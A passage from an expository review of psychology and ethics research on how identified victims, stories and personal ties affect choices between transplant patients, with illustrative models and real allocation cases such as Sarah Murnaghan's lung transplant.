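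The evidence for compassion fade is somewhat stronger. *Helping One or Helping Many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed experiments that varied the number of victims and concluded that people tend to help less as the number grows. This effect is easy to confuse with the effect of identifying a victim, because an experiment that compares one named child with a million anonymous people changes both the number and the identification. For choices between two kidney patients, the evidence on names and photographs matters more, since each option is a single person.

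### Stories about medical care

A story might change a medical decision even if a photograph does little for donations. Allbritton (2024), in *Can Brief Narratives Change Readers’ Minds About Consequential Choices?*, asked 824 psychology students to imagine having brain damage with no chance of recovery. They rated how much they would want each of ten life-extending procedures, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Most had first read factual background, either as a 203-word story or as 178 words of plain text. The text also gave either optimistic or pessimistic statistics, and the preferences of either doctors or the public.

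The story made no detectable difference compared with plain text. In Allbritton's Bayesian analysis, the data were about nine times as likely if the form of the text had no effect as if it had one. Learning that doctors overwhelmingly reject such procedures for themselves did make students want them less. Only 495 participants spent long enough on the text to have read it properly, but their results were much the same as everyone's. *Preferences Regarding End-of-Life Care Not Easily Influenced By Brief Texts* (Allbritton, McLuckie and Kim, 2017) had reported three earlier experiments in which varying the content of short passages about resuscitation had little or no effect on preferences.

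The University of Kansas' *Study shows testimonials can open acceptance to differing opinions on controversial topics* (2023) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 people who gave their views on several issues, including physician-assisted suicide, and then read a moving account of someone's experience. These accounts made people more accepting of attitudes different from their own. Watts, Moyer-Gusé and Slater (2024), in *Testimonials as motivators*, found that testimonials made people more willing than other messages did to talk with their families about the end of life, mainly because readers felt moved and became more confident about having the conversation.

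These results are compatible with Allbritton's null result. Someone can become more accepting of people who favour assisted suicide and still oppose it, and someone who already thinks a difficult conversation is a good idea may only need encouragement to have it. In Allbritton's study, a story would have had to change the care students wanted for themselves. The students didn't choose between patients, so the study doesn't show whether a story would help Ruth get a kidney ahead of a stranger.

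### One patient alone or two side by side

People who donate to Rokia usually see only her appeal, and the advantage of a single victim can disappear when people also see the alternative. In *The Singularity Effect of Identified Victims in Separate and Joint Evaluations*, also from 2005, Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single identified child than to a group when they considered each alone, but favored the group when they had to choose between the two. People who see only one appeal have little to go on except how it makes them feel, while those who see both can also take into account that the group has eight children.

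*Seven (Weak and Strong) Helping Effects Systematically Tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared three ways of testing for seven helping effects. Participants rated one medical project alone, rated two together, or had to choose between two. They preferred saving fewer lives now to saving more in the future, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more statistical ones, apparently because being identified was too weak a reason to justify leaving more people to die.

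Forcing people to choose can also reveal preferences that other questions don't. In *Moral Preferences in Helping Dilemmas Expressed by Matching and Forced Choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked participants how many male patients one project would have to save to be as attractive as a project that saved 100 female patients. Between 88 and 95 percent gave the neutral answer of 100. When these participants then had to choose between the two equal projects, over 80 percent chose to save the women. They seem to have used the patients' sex to break the tie, much as McElfresh and colleagues' participants chose the patient who had three drinks a week over the one who had four.

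A photograph of Ruth might act as a tie-breaker too. The average effect that Lee and Feeley found converts to about 0.18 on the log-odds scale of an additive model. With the weights invented earlier, an effect of that size would raise the chance that Ruth (patient A) is chosen over B from 45 percent to just under 50 percent. If the gap in B's favour were 2.8, as in one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, her chance would rise only from 5.7 to 6.8 percent. These figures assume that identifying someone affects choices between patients as much as it affects helping in general, which nobody has shown.

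Thinking about one patient rather than many can also change medical decisions, even when no patient is named. In *Discrepancy Between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) presented doctors with the same medical problem, either in one patient or in a group of similar patients. Doctors who considered an individual were more likely than those who considered a group to order an additional test and to see the patient in person. They also gave more weight to the patient's own concerns and less to general effectiveness.

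People may therefore judge a choice between A and B differently from a rule for all such patients, and official policy consists of rules. Someone who picks A because A has a dependent might reject a rule that puts everyone with a dependent first. Presenting patients in pairs may reduce this discrepancy, since each patient has concerns of their own. Researchers could check by asking some participants about a pair and others about a policy for a thousand similar pairs.

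### From donations to kidneys

Most of this evidence comes from donations, where people give up their own money and can always give nothing. If Rokia's story makes someone donate two dollars more, only the donor in the experiment loses that money. In allocation, a kidney that goes to Ruth cannot go to B. People who would gladly be more generous to a child with a photograph may be more careful when helping one patient means another goes without, although the people who moved Sheri up the list were not more careful.

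Donations are also weak evidence of moral judgement. A person who gives Rokia more than she would give to an anonymous child may simply want to, without believing that Rokia deserves more. Public policy researchers have sometimes found the opposite of what donation studies find. Hart and colleagues cite work by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing one poor person's story, perhaps because a story can lead people to blame the person in it. A paragraph about Ruth's life could hurt her in the same way if it mentioned that she used to drink heavily.

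The donation studies show which effects an experiment on kidney allocation would need to separate. Researchers could randomly show participants a photograph of patient A, patient B, both or neither, keeping the facts the same. Comparing both photographs with none would test whether photographs make people rely less on the medical facts even when neither patient gains an advantage. Other participants could read the facts about one patient as a story that adds no information. The choice between the patients in each pair should be close, so that a small influence can change it. If each person judged one pair, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to detect a rise from 45 to 50 percent in the share choosing a given patient. They would need fewer if each person judged many pairs.

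They should also ask participants both who should get the kidney and who they would give it to, because the photograph might change only the second answer. The supervisors in Batson's study, for example, favoured a worker and called doing so unfair.

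## Personal ties and personal experience: experiments and formal models

Asking people both who should get treatment and whom they would choose is especially useful when one patient is a relative. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 students at a California university both questions. The students imagined working in an emergency room after a mass shooting. Two victims arrive together, both in immediate danger of dying, but the staff can treat only one right away, and the other will probably die. The hospital has no rule for choosing between equally urgent patients.

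### Who deserves care and whom people would choose

Students rated from 0 to 5 how much each patient morally deserved to be treated first. They also rated how likely they were to choose each patient, or to flip a coin instead. The table shows the average rating of the first patient in each pair minus that of the second.

| Pair | Lead in deservingness | Lead in likelihood of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
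| Girl of 8 over woman of 80 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Own teenage daughter over teenage stranger | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| Own teenage cousin over teenage stranger | 0.62 | 1.37 |
| Policeman who stopped the shooter over the shooter | 2.58 | 2.66 |

For both relatives, the lead more than doubled when the question changed from what the patient deserved to what the student would do. The girl's lead over the old woman grew by only about half, and the policeman's hardly grew. So the students expected to favour their relatives by more than they thought the relatives deserved. Navarick and Moreno had predicted that the students would regard the patients as equally deserving, since neither teenager was responsible for being shot, but the students did not.

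Some of the reported figures cannot be right. The ratings for choosing the daughter have a mean of 4.48 and a standard deviation of 2.74, but ratings between 0 and 5 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.5. Students typed their ratings into a box, and a single student typing 55 instead of 5 would produce almost exactly the reported standard deviation. That error would raise the mean by only 0.12, so the daughter would still have a large lead without it.

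A similar error could matter more in another part of the study, where students imagined being the only nurse available when two patients called for help getting to the bathroom. When the patient left alone faced only a moderate risk of falling, the cousin's lead over the stranger in likelihood of being chosen shrank from 1.37 to 0.75. Her lead in deservingness shrank to 0.18, which was not statistically significant, and Navarick and Moreno conclude that this bias had disappeared. However, the stranger's ratings again have an impossibly large standard deviation. If one mistyped 55 is responsible, the cousin's true lead was about 0.3 and probably significant. Navarick and Moreno published their data, so other researchers can check for this error.

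A personal tie also seems to make people less willing to leave the decision to chance. In the emergency room, the coin flip got an average rating of 1.90 when one patient was a cousin, compared with 2.59 when the choice was between a homeless man and a man with a home.

Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) found a similar gap between action and judgement in a study that Navarick and Moreno summarise. People said they were more likely to kill one brother to save five other brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they rated the two acts as equally wrong.

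### What people say they should do

Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, found that personal ties affect people's answers even when researchers ask only what people *should* do. In the second of their three experiments, 306 Chinese students considered a train that was about to kill five strangers. The students could divert it onto a track where one person stood or, in another version, push one person off a footbridge to stop it. They answered for five different potential victims: a stranger, a relative, their best friend, someone they disliked and a criminal.

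When students could divert the train, 120 thought they should sacrifice the stranger but not the relative, and 7 thought the reverse. The share willing to sacrifice the relative was 37 percentage points lower than for the stranger, and the share for the best friend was 33 points lower. Because these two gaps were so similar, closeness probably mattered much more than shared genes. On the footbridge, the gap between the relative and the stranger was only 14 points, because fewer students were willing to push anyone.

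Asking people about five victims in a row encourages them to distinguish between the victims, so in the third experiment Hao and colleagues divided 628 students into five groups and asked each group about one kind of victim. Students still protected relatives and friends more than strangers, but no longer distinguished between relatives and friends.

These answers could mean that the students believed they had a special duty to people close to them. But a student might also say that she should not kill her cousin because she could not bear to do it, and Hao and colleagues did not ask the students what they would do. The dilemmas also let students avoid killing anyone by doing nothing, an option that a choice between A and B does not include.

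The "latent fairness" of the title refers to another result. Students rated how well they knew each victim, how much they liked the victim, and how strongly they thought they should or should not sacrifice the victim, on scales from 1 to 6. They protected strangers and criminals more than their ratings of familiarity and liking would suggest, and relatives somewhat less. Hao and colleagues infer that people try to stop their relationships from affecting their judgements. This inference is hard to accept, because a 4 for liking someone and a 4 for protecting them do not measure the same thing. People who simply think killing is wrong will protect a stranger they neither know nor like, even if they are not trying to correct for their relationships.

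### The same favour in different roles

People also judge others for favouring their relatives, and their judgement depends on the person's role. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) gave Americans short stories about people who help others. In one, John notices a stranger and a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years moving into apartments down the hall, and he helps only one of them.

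In the first study, 209 participants rated the moral goodness of people like John from 1 to 7. Those who helped a relative instead of a stranger averaged 5.35, and those who helped a stranger instead of a relative averaged 4.91. When only one person needed help, those who helped a stranger averaged 6.27 and those who helped a relative averaged 6.07, though this smaller difference did not appear in every later study. Participants seem to think better of someone for helping a stranger than for helping a relative, as long as no relative is left without help.

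The fifth study added stories about people whose jobs require impartiality. Debbie, for instance, is a professor, and two students ask to meet her on their only day off. One is a stranger and the other is the daughter of Debbie's cousin. The average ratings of moral goodness were:

| | Helped the relative instead of the stranger | Helped the stranger instead of the relative |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 5.33 | 4.56 |
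| Stories about impartial roles | 4.30 | 4.65 |

Participants' ratings of whether the person had fulfilled an obligation showed the same reversal. McManus and colleagues made the relatives distant and out of touch so that participants wouldn't think John owed his cousin for past favours. Closer ties may well have larger effects.

Both kinds of role exist in transplantation. Mary, who gives up her own kidney so that Carlos can get one, resembles John, while someone who writes or applies the rules for the waiting list resembles Debbie. If a survey question such as "Who should get the kidney?" doesn't specify a role, participants have to imagine one.

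Navarick and Moreno present their results as a challenge to the finding about impartial roles, since their students favoured relatives in a hospital. But the students predicted their own choices and rated patients, while McManus and colleagues' participants judged somebody else. A person can condemn a doctor for saving his own cousin first and still expect to do the same in the doctor's place. The stakes were also higher in the hospital, where the patient who isn't chosen probably dies, than in Debbie's case, where the student she turns down misses a conversation about graduate school. Navarick and Moreno themselves expect outside observers to judge the relative and the stranger differently than their students did, especially on deservingness. They suggest that hospitals without a clear basis for choosing should select patients at random.

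### Knowing someone who has had the illness

Ties can also affect how people treat strangers. Small and Simonsohn (2008), in *Friends of Victims*, found that people close to a victim of a misfortune feel more sympathy for others who suffer the same misfortune, and donate more. According to Medical Xpress' *Personal relationships increase donations* (2008), they first asked people in a train station about Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer and losing a job. People close to someone who had experienced one of these were more sympathetic to its other victims, but not to victims of the other two.

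A survey like this cannot show that the relationship caused the sympathy. People whose mothers have Alzheimer's may fear getting it themselves, and they also know more about it. Small and Simonsohn therefore created both the friendship and the misfortune in the laboratory. Some participants became "friends" within a few minutes, and the misfortune was losing $10 that the researchers had just given out. Friendship with a victim increased donations. Small and Simonsohn describe sympathy that extends to other victims of the same misfortune, whereas Medical Xpress describes the donations as going to the friend, which would only show that people help their friends. Small and Simonsohn also controlled for what participants knew, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the effect. Lin and Small (2012) add that the effect appeared even when the helper had nothing to gain economically or socially.

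This finding predicts that someone whose father was on dialysis will feel more sympathy for both A and B, since both have kidney failure, and will perhaps give more to a kidney charity. It does not predict that he will prefer A to B. Experience can affect his choice only through a difference between the patients. If his father waited six years for a transplant, he may feel more for A, who has waited longer. If his father died leaving small children, he may feel more for whichever patient has dependents. The interviewed parents who worried about favouring patients with children suspected a similar effect in themselves.

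### What patients know about illness

Experience can also teach people things that others get wrong. Patients usually rate life with their own condition as better than healthy people imagine it. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), dialysis patients and healthy people repeatedly recorded their moods during their daily lives. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, which suggests that they had largely adapted. Healthy people who predicted the patients' moods did not foresee this.

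But patients also make mistakes. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and Misremembering*, followed people with kidney failure before and after a transplant. Patients expected the transplant to improve their lives more than they later said it did. Afterwards, they also remembered life before it as worse than they had described it at the time. A current patient, a former patient and a healthy person may therefore give different accounts of life on dialysis, and the former patient's is not necessarily the best.

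The difference can affect who gets a kidney. Suppose a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with a transplant as 0.9 (all values here are invented). Someone who values a year on dialysis at 0.4 thinks a patient loses 0.5 for each year of waiting, while someone who values it at 0.6 thinks the patient loses 0.3. If both treat waiting time as a measure of suffering, the second person should give it 40 percent less weight. Experience of dialysis could therefore make someone less inclined to favour A, who has waited longer, even though they might seem biased towards patients who have waited.

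The British patients whom Gibbons and colleagues interviewed wanted long waits to count for less than they did in the official scheme. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because the patients may have had other reasons, such as wanting kidneys to go to the best-matched patients. People who answer kidney surveys without such experience may also overestimate how bad dialysis is, and the briefing in Keswani and colleagues' interviews could have added to that overestimate.

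### Choosing without knowing who you are

Another way to study personal interest is to ask people to ignore who they are. Philosophers call this reasoning behind a *veil of ignorance*, which means choosing a rule without knowing which of the affected people you will be. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applies it to whether a scarce ventilator should go to an older patient or to a younger one who would gain more years of life. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which patient they were.

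In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise made participants more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was greatest for older participants. Without the exercise they tended to oppose favouring the young, but after it they supported doing so. Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise removed a self-serving bias.

The veil-of-ignorance exercise hides people's interests from them, but it also encourages them to count life-years. Suppose you have an equal chance of being patient A, who would gain 10 years from a kidney, or patient B, who would gain 20. You would gain an average of 10 years if B gets the kidney and 5 if A does. Someone who thinks only of their own survival will therefore always choose the patient with more years to gain, whatever they think about waiting time. An older participant who changes her answer may have overcome a bias, or she may have set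 aside a sincere belief that people should be treated in the order they arrive.

If the exercise only removes self-interest, young participants should become less inclined to favour the young. If it encourages everyone to count years of life, young participants should become more inclined to favour the young, or stay the same if they already consider only years of life.

A veil is better suited to studying personal ties, because it can hide the relationship without changing the facts about the patients. Researchers could tell Ruth's brother that his sister is either patient A or patient B, without saying which, and ask who should get the kidney. They could then tell him that his sister is patient A and ask again. If he switches from B to A, the tie changed his answer, since he has learned nothing else about either patient.

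### Telling knowledge from bias

If former dialysis patients favour A more often than other people do, the reason could be either knowledge or bias. The table lists four designs that could distinguish between the two.

| Design | If experience gives knowledge | If experience causes bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tell inexperienced people what experienced people know | Their answers move towards those of experienced people | The difference remains |
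| Ask both groups to predict how other patients will rate their own lives | Experienced people predict better | They predict no better, but still favour A |
| Vary whether the patient who has waited longer resembles the judge | Waiting counts the same for every patient | Waiting counts more for patients who resemble the judge |
| Create the experience at random and give everyone the same information | The effect disappears | The effect remains |

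Small and Simonsohn's laboratory studies come closest to the last design. The effect remained when they controlled for information, so friendship must change something other than what people know. But researchers cannot assign anyone to four years of kidney failure, and losing $10 is a poor substitute. To study serious illness, researchers could question the same people before and after they fall ill or receive a transplant, which at least rules out differences between people who become patients and people who don't.

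The first design is easy to run but hard to interpret if the difference remains. A paragraph about dialysis may not convey what a patient knows, just as a description of music may not convey how it sounds. The second design avoids this problem by scoring knowledge against what other patients report, without requiring anyone to put it into words. Experience could still give the same person both better knowledge and a bias, so researchers should combine the designs instead of looking for a single explanation.

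### A tie in the additive model

In principle, an additive model can include a tie like any other feature. Suppose the judge is the brother of Ruth, patient A in the opening pair. The new feature is 1 if the patient is his sister and 0 otherwise, and its weight, invented like the others, is 1.2.

| | A − B | Invented weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | −10 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
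| Elderly dependents | +1 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| Years on the waiting list | +2 | 0.15 | +0.3 |
| Sister of the judge | +1 | 1.20 | +1.2 |

The tie raises the sum from −0.2 to 1.0, and the logistic formula then raises the probability that he chooses Ruth from 0.45 to 0.73. Since a year of life has a weight of 0.10, the tie counts as much as 12 more years of life, as though the kidney would give Ruth 22 years instead of 10. In terms of waiting time, the tie counts as much as eight years on the list.

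Even a tie this strong would not always determine the choice. If Ruth were the weaker patient in one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, where the gap was 2.8, the tie would raise her chance of being chosen from 0.06 to 0.17. Modelling a brother who always chose his sister would require a much larger weight on the tie.

The evidence also suggests that the effect of a tie depends on what is at stake, whereas the additive term assumes that it is constant. In Navarick and Moreno's study, the cousin's lead shrank when the patients risked a fall rather than death. Navarick and Moreno also describe an experiment by Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in which people decided whom to rescue from a burning building. Their inclination to help fell sharply from close relatives to distant ones and to acquaintances, but it fell much less for small everyday favours.

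A model can allow for this by multiplying what the patient stands to gain, instead of adding a fixed bonus. Suppose two patients differ only in that one is the judge's sister, and he counts each year she would gain as 1.5 years. If both patients would gain 20 years, her lead is 1.0 (3.0 against 2.0), and the probability that he chooses her is 0.73. If both would gain one year, her lead is only 0.05, and the probability is 0.51. A fixed bonus of 1.2 would give 0.77 in both cases. Researchers could therefore tell the two models apart by asking about both large and small gains.

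### Discounting by social distance

A sister and a second cousin presumably do not deserve the same multiplier. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how generosity falls as people become less close. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then made a series of choices between money for themselves and money for the person at a given place on the list. The amounts they were willing to give up fitted a simple formula:

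v = V / (1 + kN)

Here *V* is the full value of the reward, *N* is the person's place on the list, *v* is how much the reward is worth to the participant when that person receives it, and *k* says how steeply the value falls. With a *k* of 0.05:

| Place on the list (N) | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.17 |

The value falls fast at first and more slowly later. It drops by 45 percent of the full value between number 1 and number 20, but by only about 3 percent between 81 and 100. Psychologists use the same form for delayed rewards, with time in place of social distance.

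The formula gives extreme results when applied directly to kidneys. If Ruth is number 1 on her brother's list and B is number 100, Ruth's 10 years are worth 9.5 to him and B's 20 years are worth 3.3. B would have to gain more than 57 years to match Ruth. Even someone at number 39 with only 10 years to gain would come before B. This preference for close people seems far too strong for a judgement about who should get a kidney, and perhaps too strong for what many people would do. Participants in discounting experiments decide whether to give up their own money, so their answers mix a preference for close people with a preference for themselves. Ruth's brother does not give up a kidney when B gets it. The shape of the curve may still apply, but researchers would have to estimate *k* again from choices between patients.

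### Inferring how much someone cares about whom

Computer models in psychology often represent a relationship as the weight one person gives to another's welfare. Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, propose that people weight someone's interests, relative to their own, differently for a friend, a stranger and an enemy. If you give up something you want so that a colleague can have it, an observer can infer that you give the colleague's interests a high weight and that the two of you are probably friends.

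Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use such weights to explain how people acquire moral views in the first place. A child has to learn how much relatives, members of the same group and everyone else should count, and sees only a few decisions from which to learn it. The model in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* has three parts:

- a way of calculating how good an outcome is for someone who gives other people's welfare various weights;
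- a method for inferring those weights from what people do and judge;
- values that guide which weights the learner adopts.

The inference uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis after each observation. Suppose an observer thinks Ruth's brother is equally likely to ignore the tie or to give it a weight of 1.2. The brother would choose Ruth over B with a probability of 0.45 if he ignored the tie and 0.73 if he gave it that weight. After he chooses Ruth once, the probability that he favours her rises from 50 to 62 percent (0.73 divided by the sum of 0.73 and 0.45). After three such choices, it is 81 percent.

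The inference is also *hierarchical*, which means that the observer learns about groups and individuals at the same time. If nearly all the other brothers she has observed favour their sisters, she might start at 90 percent instead of 50, and one choice would raise that to 94. Information about the group lets her learn about a person from very few choices. This could help with kidney surveys, where researchers often have only 20 or 60 answers from each participant. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to judgements from the Moral Machine. The model inferred people's values from limited data and predicted which dilemmas they would find difficult. But those dilemmas were about self-driving cars, and the people at risk were not the participants' own relatives or friends.

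The third part of the model matters most for partiality. Learners can adjust their weights to match those of people whose values they share, or to fit their own attitudes. A boy who grows up among people who always put family first may adopt a high weight for relatives. He may also raise that weight because he loves his sister and wants a moral theory that fits how he feels. The model therefore allows a feeling to become a principle, without implying that the principle is correct.

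### Which answers the tie term describes

None of the kidney models described earlier includes a term for personal ties, because participants in the underlying surveys were shown only strangers. Navarick and Moreno varied the relationship in a medical setting, but they compared average ratings and did not estimate how many years of life a tie was worth. The weight of 1.2 is therefore a guess that is not based on any estimate from medical choices.

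The estimated weight would also depend on the question asked. In the triage study, the cousin's lead in deservingness was 45 percent of her lead in likelihood of being chosen. If the same ratio held for Ruth's brother, a weight of 1.2 fitted to what he would do would correspond to about 0.54 for what he thinks Ruth deserves. The two models of him would often select the same patient, but not always. If B would gain 25 years instead of 20, for example, the sum without the tie would be −0.7. The first model would then give Ruth a probability of 0.62 and the second would give her 0.46, so the first would select Ruth and the second would select B.

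Asking participants to imagine a relative is another problem. Navarick and Moreno's students were 20 years old on average, so hardly any of them can have had a teenage daughter, and they had to guess how a parent would feel. Researchers could instead ask participants to name people at several positions on a list of those closest to them, as in Jones and Rachlin's experiment, and then present one of those people as patient A. The relationship would then be real, though participants would still have to imagine the illness.

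Asking about real people raises other difficulties, because participants know things about them that the survey does not mention. A participant who reads that patient A is her cousin may think of the aunt who would grieve, of the cousin's careful habits, or of having to explain herself at the next family gathering. The fitted tie term would include all of this, though the aunt's grief is a consequence for another person and the cousin's habits are a medical consideration. McManus and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using relatives who had been out of touch for years, but this also removed most of what makes ties matter to people. Researchers could instead keep the real cousin, ask participants afterwards what they assumed about her, and then describe a stranger for whom the same assumptions hold.

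A model with a single term for ties also treats all relatives alike, though people may think they owe more to a sister than to a second cousin. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) designed two experiments partly to test whether beliefs about obligations to help depend on how closely the two people are related. A model of kidney choices would need a separate weight for each kind of tie, or a formula such as Jones and Rachlin's to connect the weights. It would also need to let the weights change with the judge's role.

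Estimating the basic effect would not require a large study. If a tie moves the probability from 0.45 to 0.73, two groups of about 45 people each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, compared with about 1,560 per group for the small effect that a photograph might have. One group would see the pair with A as a stranger, and the other would see it with A as someone they had named. Each participant should also judge pairs with different numbers of life-years, so that the researchers can work out the exchange rate between the tie and life-years.

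Even a precise estimate would not show whether people endorse the weight they give to a tie. McManus and colleagues recount that the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that we should value strangers and loved ones similarly, spent more on his mother when she developed Alzheimer's disease than his own arguments allowed. A model fitted to his spending would have a larger tie term than one fitted to his arguments. Singer remarked that impartiality was perhaps harder than he had thought, because "it is different when it's your mother". He may have been admitting a weakness or starting to doubt the principle, and neither model would show which. Researchers could get a more explicit answer from Ruth's brother by telling him that he treats being his sister as worth 12 years of life, and asking whether B's brother should be allowed to do the same.

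## Real allocation decisions and policy debates

Most participants described so far judged imaginary patients or gave away small sums of money. Decisions about real patients also involve lawyers, budgets and reporters, so it is harder to isolate the influence of a patient's story or a personal tie to the patient. But these decisions can show whether people still make exceptions when someone else may go without treatment as a result.

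### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

In early June 2013, ten-year-old Sarah Murnaghan was in hospital in Philadelphia with cystic fibrosis, close to death and waiting for a lung transplant. Henderson and Chevinsky (2014), in *Medical Ethics and the Media*, report that the transplant network ranked adults and older children by a score based on how far their disease had progressed and how long they could expect to live. Children under 12 had a separate system for children's lungs, which ranked them mainly by when they joined the waiting list. Sarah's family argued that this cut her off from most of the supply, because the pool of lungs from adults was more than 50 times larger.

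Her parents took her story to the national news and sued in federal court. On June 5, Judge Michael Baylson directed the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to suspend the under-12 rule temporarily. The network then set up a one-year appeals process for all children under 12 whose doctors thought they might benefit from adult lungs. Sarah's first transplant failed, but her second, from an adult donor, was working well enough a year later for her to breathe unassisted. In June 2014, the network's board voted to keep the new arrangement.

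Other children used it too. By the end of 2013, according to Sarah's mother, about ten children who would previously have been ineligible had joined the adult list, and at least one had received a transplant. Her count does not show how those children fared, or what happened to the adults and adolescents who would otherwise have been offered the lungs. In Batson's experiment, participants knew that moving Sheri up the list would push other children down. The people who lost out to Sarah were never named, and perhaps nobody could have identified them.

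The family may simply have had a good argument, so the case is not clear evidence of the identified-victim effect in national policy. Henderson and Chevinsky report that fewer children under 12 than older patients received even one offer of lungs. The share of children aged 6 to 11 who died within a year of joining the list had also risen, from 26 to 30 percent, after the network revised its system in 2010. However, children of that age died on the list at about the same rate as adults, and more offers would probably not improve their long-term survival much. The publicity may have made officials care more about Sarah than about other patients, or it may have made them examine a rule that was already doubtful. The lawsuit also matters because officials have to obey a judge's order, unlike press coverage, which they can ignore.

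The board's 2014 vote is slight evidence that the old rule was doubtful, because Sarah no longer needed lungs by then. However, restoring the old rule would have taken away an option from other sick children, which is harder than never having offered it.

One case is enough to show that a family's campaign can lead to a new national rule. We can learn little from it about how often this happens, because few people hear about the campaigns that fail. We also do not know what would have happened to an equally sick child whose parents stayed silent. Researchers could learn more by following every child who appealed and comparing those who had press coverage with those who did not, although parents with stronger cases may also be more likely to call reporters.

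### A committee in Seattle and a boy in Oregon

Fifty years earlier, a committee in Seattle had chosen dialysis patients without any formula. The city's new dialysis centre had far too few places for everyone with kidney failure. Doctors first ruled out medically unsuitable patients, then the committee's seven anonymous members, most of them not doctors, picked from the rest. In *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*, a 1962 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Shana Alexander reported that the members considered factors including candidates' age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, education, occupation and future potential.

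Keswani and colleagues' interviewees would argue about several of these facts six decades later. But every candidate in Seattle had a life story, so the advantage went to those whose lives the committee members approved of. In 1968, the psychiatrist David Sanders and the legal scholar Jesse Dukeminier complained that the committee favoured respectable middle-class people, and joked that the solitary writer Henry David Thoreau would have stood little chance there.

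The committee's choices alone don't prove that its members were partial to people like themselves, because someone who sincerely thinks that dependents should count also has to know whether a patient has any. Comparing those choices with the choices of a second committee that saw only the medical facts and the number of dependents would have shown how the rest of the biography affected decisions. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly all Americans with kidney failure, and most people who needed dialysis could then get it.

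Oregon also faced a case like Sarah's, but kept its rule. In 1987, the state stopped paying for most transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and spent the money on basic care for more people. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant that his family could not afford. His case became national news and strangers gave tens of thousands of dollars, but he died that December before the family had raised enough. Legislators reconsidered the policy early in 1988 and refused to restore the funding.

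So heavy publicity about a sick child does not always change a rule, even when it brings in donations. But the two cases differ in too many ways to show why only one campaign succeeded. Sarah's parents could sue while she was alive, whereas Coby had died by the time the legislators voted. Giving Sarah access to adult lungs did not require a new budget, while paying for transplants in Oregon would have taken money from other patients' care.

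### Exceptions for a girl with cancer

In a discussion among people who help run a health system, researchers can hear the moment when someone makes an exception. Bomhof, Smids and colleagues (2024) held three such discussions in the Netherlands in early 2023 for *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*. Each lasted about four hours and had seven or eight participants, including a doctor, an insurer, a policymaker, a patient representative, a member of the public and someone from the pharmaceutical industry.

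Participants discussed drugs that the Dutch government has put on hold because of their cost. Insurers do not have to pay for such a drug while the government assesses it and negotiates the price, a process that took 510 days on average in 2021 and 2022. Most participants opposed letting patients buy these drugs themselves, because only some could afford to and Dutch health care rests on solidarity and equal access.

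Some participants wavered when another participant described a particular patient, even a fictitious one. One man who had said he was against private payment found it acceptable for a four-year-old girl with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. He said he struggled with this and did not know why he thought so, but suggested it might be because she had her whole life ahead of her. Another participant thought inequality might not matter so much if it saved young children's lives, but asked what kind of system would be left if exceptions became the rule.

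The man's suggestion matters because every four-year-old has a whole life ahead. Participants had also named youth, severe illness, a highly effective treatment and the lack of alternatives as general reasons to give access. The girl may have reminded him of a principle he already held, in which case he should make the same exception for a category, such as all children under ten with a curable cancer. If he would allow it only after hearing about one girl, then her being a particular child partly explains his answer. Bomhof and colleagues did not compare the two ways of putting the question, so their dialogues show that people change their minds in this way, but not why.

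Making an exception here also took little from other patients. A family that buys a drug does not deprive another patient of it, although participants did worry about doctors' time and hospital beds. Someone who would let the girl's parents pay for the drug might still refuse to give her a kidney ahead of a person who had waited longer.

Participants in another of the dialogues said they would weigh the arguments quite differently when face to face with a patient in the consulting room, especially one the doctor had treated for years. This is only a prediction about how doctors would behave, but it is consistent with Navarick and Moreno's study, in which students expected to favour a relative by more than they thought the relative deserved.

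### Exceptions written into the rule

A group of Canadians dealt with exceptions differently. *Public values and guiding principles for implementing epitope compatibility in kidney transplantation* (Slomp, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 members of the public who met online for five two-hour sessions in late 2021 to advise on a more precise way of matching kidneys to patients. The method matches epitopes, which are small segments of the markers by which the immune system recognises foreign cells. Closer matching could make kidneys last longer, but patients with rare epitopes might wait longer for a match.

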